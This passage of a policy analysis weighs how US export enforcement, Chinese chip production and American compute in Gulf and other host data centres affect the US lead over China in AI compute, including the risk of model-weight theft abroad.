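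Chinese production will probably matter more than the hubs by the end of the decade. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares two American policies. Under the strict one, Washington enforces the rules on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Under the transactional one, Chinese companies rent compute through the big American cloud providers. Rhodium then estimates how many times China's compute the United States will have in 2030:

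| American policy | China fails to expand chip production | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes the biggest difference if Chinese factories do badly. If they do well, the American lead under the strict policy is no larger than it would be under the transactional policy with a weak Chinese industry. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between the two policies, because officials worry about Chinese retaliation and the White House keeps changing its advisers.

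Rhodium finds that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027, from 6 times to 12. At 3.25 months per doubling, this would add about three months to the lead. Because that estimate covers rentals, smuggling and H200 sales together, it seems unlikely that the rental rule alone could add six months to the gap between models.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that abundant power helps China run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 per cent of the AI chips Huawei is making this year use Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, or on slower substitutes.

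Huawei says its Ascend 960DT training chip will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Lau expects Tencent to rely on domestic chips in the long run.

### American compute in host countries

The hubs also hold some American compute, but nobody seems to have published how much of it American developers use for their most advanced models. The amount must be small, because all countries other than the United States and China hold only about 3 million H100e in total, according to figures from Epoch AI and Stanford. Chinese companies rent roughly a third of that, and Europe, Japan and India have much of the rest.

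The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 250,000 H100e, or 2 per cent of the American total. Even if OpenAI used all of it to train models, the formula gives an extra lead of about three days. The whole five-gigawatt campus would add about two months to the lead if it were running today. But it will take years to build, and American capacity will grow in the meantime. If American AI data centres use 50 gigawatts by then, the campus would add about two weeks.

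Those figures also assume that the chips would otherwise have gone unused. Amazon says it will not have enough computing to meet demand this year or next. If it is short of chips rather than power, the gain is close to zero.

American companies have to weigh this small gain against the risk of losing a model. Someone who stole the weights of the best American model from a foreign data centre could close the whole gap of six months or more, at least until the next model came out. On the two-week estimate, the risk of training or storing such a model in the Gulf would outweigh the gain if it raised the chance of theft by more than about 7 percentage points. Only the extra risk counts, because models can be stolen from American data centres too. Companies can avoid most of it by keeping their newest models in the United States and using foreign sites to serve customers with older ones. That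 decision is largely theirs because BIS dropped its control on model weights in November.

The United States and China also compete for customers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Although this does not help China train a better model, it helps Chinese developers win users they lack the chips to serve themselves. The November rule was not designed to stop this.
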